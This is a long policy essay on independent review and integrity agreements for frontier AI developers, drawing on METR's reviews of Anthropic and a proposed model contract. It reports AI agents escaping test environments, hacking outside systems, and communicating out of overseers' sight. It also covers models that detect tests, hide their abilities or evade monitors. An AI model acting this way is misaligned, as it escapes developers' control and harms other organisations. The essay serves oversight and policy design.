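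Hacking incidents involving Anthropic's Claude models show the value of a control test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the models got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it online. A reviewer could easily have missed the error when reading a description of the test environment, but would have found it in minutes by trying to open an outside website from within it. One outside partner had built all four tests, so the reviewer would have needed access to that partner's work as well as Anthropic's.

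Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, is low. The argument combines eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment Anthropic has not found is very unlikely, and that the company has thought of the main ways harm could occur. A reviewer can test parts of this argument but has to judge how likely an undiscovered problem is, because no record or trial can settle that. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

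### How many clean tests a rare failure takes

Some AI failures are tolerable only if they are extremely rare, and the sampling that works for billing errors cannot show that they are. A clean sample of 50 insurance claims rules out error rates above about 5.8%. The same formula gives the number of clean trials, *n*, needed to rule out a failure rate of *p* or more with 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3/*p* when *p* is small

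| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million |

If one trial fails, the reviewer needs about 4.7 million trials in total to support the one-in-a-million claim. Three million short answers might cost $30,000 at one cent each. Three million tasks in which a model works alone for hours would cost $30 million at $10 each, and someone would still have to judge the results. One in a million is not an especially strict standard, because a system that handled 100 million requests a day would still fail 100 times a day.

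The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a tester produces three million prompts by rewording 1,000 questions, and all versions of a question pass or fail together. The tester then has only 1,000 independent trials, enough to rule out failure rates above about 0.3%.

The trials must also resemble real use, which is harder to arrange. An attacker searches for the one wording that works, so a low average failure rate on typical requests offers little protection. A model that can detect tests is a worse problem, because three million clean results would show only how it behaves when it detects one.

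### Other evidence a reviewer could use

A reviewer can avoid some of these difficulties by testing what a model can do. If it cannot carry out a dangerous task even when skilled testers push it to, its intentions matter much less. This evidence is strong only until a more capable model arrives, and it depends on the model not hiding its abilities.

Testing safeguards separately can also reduce the number of trials. Suppose a harmful request has to get past two filters, and each misses one in 1,000. If the misses are unrelated, both filters fail together once in a million. The reviewer then needs about 3,000 trials of each filter without a miss, instead of three million of the pair, though with slightly lower confidence. But if a tenth of the requests that get past the first filter also get past the second, the pair fails once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. The reviewer should therefore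 test the second filter on requests that have already got past the first.

Records of what models have actually done are a third source, and a developer has far more of them than a drug maker has consulting contracts. After its incidents, Anthropic searched them in three rounds:

1. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents and disclosed them on July 30.
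2. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, it noticed a set that the first scan had missed. It scanned these too and found a fourth incident, from January.
3. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The company found no further cases as serious as the first four.

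A random sample would have been nearly useless. If the first three incidents appeared in one transcript each, a sample of 50 from the 141,000 transcripts would have had about a 0.1% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have had to read about 89,000 transcripts. When events are rare, it makes more sense to search every transcript and then test how reliably the search finds them.

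An outsider could test the search by planting transcripts of known misconduct and counting how many it finds. An outsider could also check that the list of transcripts is complete, since Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident by leaving out the records that contained it. Because Claude was judging the conduct of Claude models, an outsider might also repeat part of the review with people or another company's model.

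Company records are limited too, because they cannot show a kind of harm that has not happened yet or misconduct that the developer kept no record of. Interviews with staff, notes of near misses and minutes of release decisions can help a reviewer learn what the logs omit.

### METR's review of the misalignment claim

METR attempted the hardest kind of check when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk from misalignment was low. In the review, published on October 20, 2026 as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. They could see passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, but could not independently check whether the report was accurate.

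The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

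This is a much weaker endorsement than "METR agrees that risk was low" implies. If the models were safe mainly because they could not do much harm, the conclusion will not apply to more capable ones. Anyone who read only the public report would also have thought the monitoring was better than it was, which is a good reason to let an outsider read the full version.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions after hearing the company's comments. Even an unused veto right makes published reviews weaker evidence in general, because the public may never hear about the reviews that a developer blocks.

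An earlier review seems to have had a practical effect. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR also published an updated review that anticipated changes to the public report. The February report relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers did not consider whether leaving out the underlying evidence was appropriate.

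### METR's assessment of research speed

METR had much better access for its next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a developer whose models help build their successors may have less time to test each one.

From August 12 to October 29, METR had a team at Anthropic equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Some of the data concerned unreleased models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR did not request or receive access to those models, and that Anthropic could decline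 individual requests.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate, and its team was not unanimous. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Analysis | Estimated speed compared with the earlier period |
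|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain.

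METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic decided which non-public information METR could publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could state that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly what evidence is missing, but they must trust METR for much of the conclusion.

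#### A threshold that is hard to measure

The assessment bears directly on a commitment in Anthropic's safety framework, which has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause.

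Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa recounts that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

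A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought from reading it that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November.

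Anthropic had already said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. METR may have influenced the wording or the timing, but the earlier filing suggests that the company was already moving toward that conclusion.

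Checking whether a developer acts once it reaches a threshold is, in principle, a step check. In this case, the reviewer first had to decide whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so they could not settle whether the true figure was above or below 2. Whoever makes that judgment in effect decides when the developer's duty to act begins. The outside review was valuable because it showed how close the call was, which the public report had not.

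### Proposals for formal audits

METR negotiated its access case by case. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard system instead. Auditors with deep access to non-public information would verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good practice elsewhere. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its defences against theft and how it makes safety decisions.

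Because audits differ in depth, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels:

- At level 1, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mainly assess particular systems. They recommend this as the minimum for frontier AI.
- Level 2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
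- At levels 3 and 4, auditors take still less for granted. At level 4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

Current auditors therefore cannot rule out that a determined developer is deceiving them. Purdue's reviewer could not have ruled out deception either, but it had decades of accounting practice to draw on.

AI systems change so quickly that an annual review like the drug industry's could be out of date within weeks. Under the proposal, an auditor would therefore state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse once those assumptions no longer held. Slow-changing matters such as governance would get periodic reviews, a new release or a serious incident would trigger another review, and software would monitor the parts that change daily.

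The proposal has many authors, including staff of METR and Apollo Research. Both organizations already assess developers' models and could gain work from a larger auditing system, but the proposal is open about how much of that system does not exist yet.

In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Homewood, Williams and colleagues propose a narrower review, in which an outside reviewer would assess only whether a developer is following its own safety framework. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but also to cost money, create security risks and possibly damage the developer's reputation. For each design choice, such as who does the review and what the public learns, they set out a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option, so a developer could start small.

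A compliance review is mostly step checks and control tests, so it is the closer match to an independent review organization's work. A weak framework would make the review easy to pass, as it would the FRONTIER Act's annual audit.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of auditing. Nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and developers do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. This is a serious objection to audits that claim to certify low risk, but it has much less force against checking whether a developer ran the tests it promised or whether its test environment is offline.

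### The shortage of reviewers

METR's November assessment took roughly 28 person-weeks and covered one question at one company. Anthropic's risk report covers three areas: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Reviewing all three in the same depth twice a year at five developers would take about 840 person-weeks a year, or some 18 people working full time. Five developers is a realistic minimum, since METR lists five companies with which it has run pilot assessments.

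Eighteen people is a small number, but few people have the necessary skills, and AI developers also want to hire them. During the assessment, Anthropic offered a job to a member of METR's team. The person declined, and a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed their work.

Dividing the work among reviewers with different skills would help. A security firm can test whether a network is isolated, and an accountant can check whether a report went out on time. Only risk judgments and the harder tests of controls need specialists in frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia, and that the field create a tiered accreditation programme. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of US public companies, because rapid growth could turn audits into box-ticking.

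### Dependence on the developer

Drug companies choose and pay their own reviewers. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it used the company's models for free, mostly to analyse data. The lack of payment removes much of the financial conflict, but METR still depends on Anthropic for access. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

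Midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. This was one of the easier things to verify, because a company's records should largely contain the figures, but a company can withdraw even a simple check if the reviewer has no right to the data.

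Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but METR relies on a promise from Anthropic rather than the legal authority that bank supervisors have.

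That promise is nonetheless substantial. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that since October six METR staff have had desks, company equipment and access to internal tools at Anthropic. METR has also repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in its published work, which counts against the charge that it is simply captive. But the public cannot tell how METR would act if a harsh finding were likely to end the arrangement.

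Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial ties, use standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also call for new ways to pay auditors. One possible starting point is the Gujarat pollution experiment, which assigned auditors randomly and paid them from a central fund. But waiting periods would shrink the already small pool of auditors, since many qualified people come from the developers. A central fund would solve the problem of pay, but it would not give auditors the right to enter a developer's premises.

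### Trade secrets

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he defended them because the withheld details had commercial value and might help rival developers speed up. This is partly a safety argument, since publishing ways to make faster progress could speed up the whole industry. But it also suits a company with rivals, and outsiders cannot judge whether each redaction was necessary.

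Outside reviews can be less secretive than this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside their companies for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that it had left out nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. Evidence about whether a company's safeguards work may be easier to publish than evidence about how it trains its models.

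When some material must stay secret, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive parts to only a few auditors, on site and under strict confidentiality. The public would get a redacted report, while the company's board and in some cases a regulator would get the full one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the redactions as a necessary tradeoff for having the November assessment, but wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

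Sharing the full report with officials would only partly address Cotra's concern. If the methods are still unsettled, other researchers need to see the evidence to find mistakes in them, and a regulator is a poor substitute for those researchers. But sharing the report would bring AI reviews up to the drug industry's standard in one respect, because the inspector general receives every drug maker's review.

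## A model agreement for an AI developer, clause by clause

No published proposal appears to use corporate integrity agreements as a template for AI developers. The closest work is a report from the research institute RAND on how the US government and AI developers could improve the industry's security. It draws on compliance regimes in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors. The model agreement below is therefore new, and is based on the health care record. "The agency" means whichever public body signs it, such as a state attorney general.

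| Clause | Drug industry | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A fraud settlement | Change: a settlement over a safety failure, including one during testing |
| Term | Five years | Copy, but revise the technical terms for each new model |
| Reviewer | The company chooses and pays | Change: the agency chooses, and pays from a fund the developer fills |
| Certifications | Departments comply and the programme works | Change: staff ran the promised tests and kept safeguards on |
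| Reportable events | 30 days after the company decides one exists | Change: 72 hours after anyone records the facts |
| Staff channels | To the compliance officer | Copy, and add a protected channel to the reviewer |
| Rules on conduct | Rare, and mostly for repeat offenders | Change: a few from the first day |
| Penalties | $1,000 to $50,000, then exclusion | Change the sums; drop exclusion for limits on single models |
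| Publication | The agreement, but not the reviews | Change: publish redacted reviews and counts of events |
| Extension | Rare | Change: the agency can extend after a material breach |

### Trigger and term

An AI developer could sign the agreement when it settles a case over a safety failure, as a drug maker signs a corporate integrity agreement when it settles a fraud case. Failures during testing and internal use should count too, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI had released the models involved.

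California's suit over the Hugging Face hack could produce an integrity agreement. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices. An order to stop a public nuisance has to specify what the company must do each week, and an integrity agreement already lists such duties. A settlement could also take effect long before a trial ended.

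Governments could use the same clauses without waiting for a developer to commit an offence. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audit requirements into public purchasing, with the strictest ones for areas such as defence and health. These requirements would bind only developers that want to sell to the government.

The five-year term is worth copying because misconduct can stay hidden for years, and a developer could easily wait out a short agreement. The technical terms would become outdated much sooner, so they belong in an annex that the parties revise for each new frontier model, and at least every six months. If the parties cannot agree on a revision, the old annex should stay in force so that the developer gains nothing by stalling.

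### The reviewer

The drug industry's rule that the company picks its own reviewer is the clause that most needs to change. If there were a handful of qualified organisations, an agency could copy the Gujarat experiment by assigning reviewers at random, paying them from a central fund and repeating some of their checks.

The agreement must also give the reviewer a right of access. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. On November 16 the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil separate commitments it made under a White House accord. A contract would contain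 one set of terms and give someone the right to enforce them.

Those terms should cover test logs, monitoring records, the models' internals, the allocation of computing power, minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff. They should also apply to outside firms that build tests for the developer. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should set their own measures instead of only validating the ones a company has chosen. The developer should be able to correct factual errors in a draft report but not veto it.

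### Certifications by executives and directors

Drug executives certify that their departments comply with all the applicable rules. An AI executive cannot honestly certify that a model is safe, since even an outside reviewer with good access can only judge that risk. The statement should instead cover things that the signer can check and an investigator can later disprove:

> I am responsible for testing models before release. This quarter I read the test logs, monitoring records and staff reports listed in the annex, and I questioned the people who wrote them. Except as listed below, my department ran every test and kept active every safeguard that the safety framework of [date] requires, for models in internal use and models on sale. I have listed every incident I know of and every change to the framework since my last statement. I do not certify that the models are safe. I understand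 that the agency will rely on this statement.

The second sentence makes it harder for the signer to plead ignorance, as GSK's executives could under the words "to the best of my knowledge". The list of exceptions also comes from GSK's agreement. Each department that trains, tests, secures or releases models needs its own signer, and one senior executive should be responsible for the whole. Anthropic similarly proposed legislation under which each developer would name the officer primarily responsible for carrying out its framework.

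The date in the statement matters because a developer can have more than one framework. OpenAI has two, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), the coalition that opposed its restructuring. The older Preparedness Framework covers models that only OpenAI's staff use, and calls for a halt to further development once a model reaches critical capabilities. In May 2026 the company published a narrower framework, which mostly covers models released to customers, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. An executive could truthfully certify compliance with the newer framework while the company ignored a promise found only in the older one. The agreement should name the stronger framework and require the agency's consent before the developer weakens it.

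Directors should sign a separate statement that they have met the reviewer and the head of safety without managers present. In it, they should explain how they responded to each recommendation and list every release they delayed or allowed against advice. OpenAI's safety committee would have entries for this list, since its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's suit against Altman that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has any staff of its own. The agreement should require the developer to pay for staff, because the board must make a reasonable inquiry before it signs and needs people to carry it out.

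### Reportable events

A drug maker must report a probable violation of law within 30 days of determining that one exists. Both halves of that rule would fail at an AI developer. An agent can do something alarming without breaking any law, and a company can take weeks to decide what it has seen. A better definition would read:

> A reportable event occurs when, in training, testing or use, a model (1) reaches a computer system, network, account or other agent that the developer meant to keep it away from, whether or not harm results; (2) disables, evades or deceives a monitor; or (3) runs while a safeguard that this agreement requires is off. The developer must notify the agency and the reviewer within 72 hours after any employee, contractor or automated monitor first records facts that would lead a reasonable person with relevant expertise to suspect such an event. It must send a full account,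 including the cause, within 30 days.

The agents' escape at OpenAI is a good test of this definition. The dates come from Not For Private Gain's account, which relies largely on what OpenAI has disclosed.

| 2026 | What happened | Drug-industry wording | Wording above |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Staff saw agents from separate test environments talking on an improvised message board, but did not grasp what it meant | No report | Notice within 72 hours |
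| June 27 | Staff linked suspicious activity to an evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required" | Probably no report | Notice by June 30 |
| July 4 | Agents crashed an internal server; OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on July 7 | Depends on what OpenAI concluded | Notice by July 7 |
| Later in July | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face; OpenAI realised a week later, after Hugging Face had gone public | Within 30 days of that point | Within 72 hours of that point |

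The new wording would have produced the first notice about two months before the attack, because it applies even if no one understands what they saw. The last row shows a limit of this wording. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations, so they recorded nothing that would have started the reporting period. The third part of the definition would make the absence of those monitors reportable in itself, provided the annex required them.

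A definition this broad could also flood the agency with trivial reports, so it has to exclude ordinary testing. It should not cover an agent that breaks into a practice server built for that purpose, or one that tries a blocked connection and fails, though the developer should log such failed attempts for the reviewer. The attacks by Anthropic's models would count under the first part of the definition, even though the company had told Claude it was in a simulation.

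A shared definition would also make incident counts comparable. According to the complaint, OpenAI told California's investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The other 50 or so may have been too minor to publish or too embarrassing, and outsiders cannot tell which. Researchers had suggested that OpenAI knew by June that its agents had hijacked a German website, and Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked the company when it learned of other such cases and why it had not disclosed them.

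### Staff channels

Most drug makers' agreements began with a whistleblower suit, so insiders' reports deserve at least as much attention as outside reviews. An AI developer's agreement can copy the internal reporting channel from the inspector general's new template. Arnold & Porter note that companies under the template are expected to track concerns raised by email or with a manager, as well as formal hotline complaints. At an AI developer, that would include an engineer's message about a strange log file. After the attack, one OpenAI employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which is the kind of concern that should be logged before anything goes wrong.

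An AI agreement should give staff a protected way to contact the outside reviewer, which the drug agreements do not provide. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows why staff need one.

#### The three dismissed researchers

Around the start of that month, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

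OpenAI says an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations. It did not say publicly what the violations were, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack.

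The researchers dispute this. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports Korbak's statement that OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, give their side of each case:

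- **Korbak** tried to follow the company's policies as they then stood. The investigation had no precedent, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for it.
- **Balesni** was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. Board members and senior executives knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- **Wang** had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

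They also deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They fear their dismissal will make colleagues afraid to speak, and they ask the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts. The researchers have given far more detail, but they have an obvious interest in the outcome, and an employer may have legal reasons to say little about people it has dismissed. Both accounts could be partly true if the staff broke a written policy that everyone had been ignoring.

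#### What a protected channel would have settled

Under the model agreement, any employee or contractor could give the reviewer information about a reportable event or the safety framework without asking permission. They would send it through a secure system that logs what was sent and to whom, and the agency would hold the log. Punishing someone for using the system would be a material breach. If the developer dismissed a member of its safety staff, it would have to give the agency its reasons in writing within ten days.

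This would probably have settled Korbak's case. The agreement would have protected him if he had sent METR material about the attack through the channel, but not if he had sent it another way or sent something unrelated. In either of those cases, OpenAI could have pointed to the log. The agency could have answered the question in days. It should do so itself, not the reviewer, because METR was a party to the conversations.

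The channel would have done less for the others, because Balesni's contacts were with other companies and Wang's case centered on an email account. The duty to give written reasons would still have helped, because the agency could have checked whether OpenAI treated other staff the same way for similar lapses. SB 53 already protects employees who report serious dangers, but it may not cover the routine conversations with a private evaluator that provide much of the information for an outside review.

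### Rules on conduct

The inspector general restricted Novartis's paid speaker events only after ten years of procedural rules. An AI agreement should begin with a few flat rules on the activities that have already gone wrong:

1. The developer may not run a hacking test until a second team has tried to reach the internet from inside the test environment and failed.
2. It may not run such a test with monitoring off.
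3. After an escape, it must stop tests of that kind until the reviewer confirms the repair.
4. It may not tie the bonuses of people who test or approve models to a launch date.

A reviewer can check all four from records or with a simple trial. The third is based on approval in advance, which did far more than lawsuits to reduce unnecessary ambulance rides. OpenAI resumed its evaluations three days after the agents crashed its server, and the agents soon found another way to communicate. Under this rule, someone with no stake in the schedule would first have had to agree that the patch worked. The reviewer should have a deadline, perhaps five working days, because a developer could otherwise reasonably complain of open-ended delay.

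The fourth clause follows GSK's rule on sales bonuses. Some of these clauses would require little change because developers have begun to adopt similar rules. Since the attack, OpenAI has said it is building more isolated test environments, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. A contract would at least stop a developer from loosening its new safeguards as soon as they delay a product, as GSK's agreement kept its bonus reform in force until the term ended.

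Flat rules cannot cover dangers nobody has foreseen, so the agreement still needs some procedure. The template's annual risk assessment is easy to adapt. A committee identifies risks, judges how severe they are, ranks them, writes a plan for the main ones and monitors whether the plan works. An AI developer would need to repeat this for every new frontier model.

### Penalties

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in yearly revenue. It earns about $1,600 every second, which makes the existing penalties easy to compare:

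| Penalty | Amount | Share of yearly revenue | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report 30 days late, at the drug industry's $2,500 a day | $75,000 | 0.00015% | 47 seconds |
| Maximum for one violation of SB 53 | $1 million | 0.002% | About 11 minutes |
| Maximum under the EU AI Act, at 3% | $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |

California's suit seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI and the nonprofit that controls it. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two would owe a total of $400,000, or about four minutes of this developer's revenue. A court might instead count every customer who read a misleading claim, which could make the total enormous. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

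The third penalty is 1,500 times the second, a gap much like the one between the inspector general's stipulated penalties and exclusion. The model agreement fills it as follows:

1. **Late report or missed meeting:** 0.001% of yearly revenue a day, or $500,000. Thirty days would cost $15 million.
2. **False certification or hidden event:** 0.1% of revenue, or $50 million. The executive responsible also loses that year's bonus.
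3. **Broken rule on conduct, or a safeguard left unrepaired:** limits on one model until the reviewer confirms the repair. The agency could bar new customers, cut the model's agents off from the internet or hold back its release.
4. **Repeated breaches:** a pause on the release of all new models.
5. **Continued refusal to comply:** 3% of revenue, or $1.5 billion.

The third step creates most of the pressure to comply. If the new model would earn $10 billion a year, each week's delay costs the developer up to $192 million, less whatever customers spend on its older models in the meantime. A company that repairs the fault quickly therefore loses far less than one that argues about it. The agency would also be more willing to use this penalty than exclusion, because existing customers would keep the products they already have.

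A long pause would cost more than the largest fine, so the agreement should also limit the agency's power. Thirty days at the same rate would cost about $820 million. After thirty days, the agency should have to persuade an independent judge to renew the order. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from ARI, an advocacy group that favours federal regulation, likewise calls for a "fair and clearly defined procedure" to restrict or pause a model. Published reasons and a quick appeal would make it harder for officials to use a safety clause to punish a company for something else.

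For an AI developer, as for a drug maker, reporting an event has to cost less than hiding it. With a $50 million penalty and a 20% chance of discovery, hiding an event costs only $10 million on average. The agreement should therefore impose no fine for an event the developer reports on time, though the developer would still have to repair the fault.

The agreement should also let the agency demand penalties directly, as the inspector general can under drug companies' agreements, instead of asking a court to enforce every promise. The agency should be able to penalise breaches discovered up to five years after the agreement ends, which Purdue's agreement did not allow.

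### Publication and extension

The inspector general usually keeps reviews secret, which would do more harm in AI than in the drug industry because methods of measuring AI risks are still unsettled. The reviewer should publish each report within 30 days, after the developer has proposed redactions. The agency would get the full text and settle disputes over redactions. The reviewer could say whether anything redacted affected its conclusions. Details of a security flaw could stay secret until the flaw was fixed. Every quarter the developer would publish the number of reportable events of each type, without names, so that the public could learn the totals without waiting for a lawsuit.

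The agreement should specify in detail what a public report must cover. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires a report at least once a year on the company's "progress toward its mission", but specifies almost nothing else about it. Not For Private Gain had to draw up its own list of eight topics the first report should cover, beginning with what the company considers a safety decision.

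The agency should be able to extend the agreement without a new lawsuit, which Novartis's extension depended on. After a hearing, it could add up to two years for each material breach. A developer with three clean years would earn less frequent reviews. Before the end of the fourth year, the developer would have to write a plan for the measures it intended to keep, like Veloxis, but would also have to publish it. When the agreement ended, the agency should state only which duties the reviewer had checked, so that the developer could not cite a general finding of compliance in court, as Purdue did.

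### Four objections

#### Safety standards are too unsettled to certify against

An accountant knows what a correct invoice looks like, but there is no agreed test for whether a model might escape human control. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for federal rules covers overriding state law much more completely than it covers measurement methods, thresholds and the bodies that would assess developers, most of which do not exist yet.

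The sample certification avoids much of this difficulty because it covers only whether staff ran tests and kept safeguards on. But it cannot make a weak framework strong. ARI (2026) proposes that the federal government hold every covered developer's framework to minimum standards. Until such standards exist, the agency would have to bargain for particular safeguards in the annex, and some of its choices would be wrong. Revising the annex every six months limits the damage from a bad choice.

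#### An agreement may come too late

Drug makers sign integrity agreements after the harm has occurred, often years later. If an AI developer's first serious failure were a catastrophe, an agreement signed afterwards would be worthless. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

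Smaller failures may come first, as they did in 2026, when OpenAI lost control of agents dozens of times and none of the known incidents was catastrophic. An agreement triggered by a failure of that size would bind the developer while its models could still do only limited damage. But the next developer may not get a warning, and an agency may not act on one within months. The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on agreements alone. Duties that apply before anything goes wrong have to come from legislation, and an agreement can add to them for a company that has shown it needs more supervision.

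#### The agreement binds one company and leaves its rivals free

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The objection has some merit, since models from Anthropic and Meta have also broken into other organisations' systems. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the wider danger that labs can undercut competitors by spending less on safety, so when one lab weakens its standards, the others feel pressure to follow.

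Some clauses would slow a developer more than others. Quarterly certifications and a log of incidents would hardly slow a company with billions in revenue. A required pause after an agent escapes might, although a rival whose agents had also escaped would take a considerable legal risk by carrying on.

An agency could also deal with several developers together, as the Justice Department did with the hip and knee implant makers in 2007. A lawsuit that four advocacy groups filed in November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies could provide an occasion. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents at more than one developer, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. The groups are private parties and may lose, but a joint settlement could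 bind most of the industry to the same rules. If only one developer will sign, the agreement could delay its most expensive rules until a set number of competitors accept similar ones, but the reporting duties should start immediately.

#### The parties bargain in private

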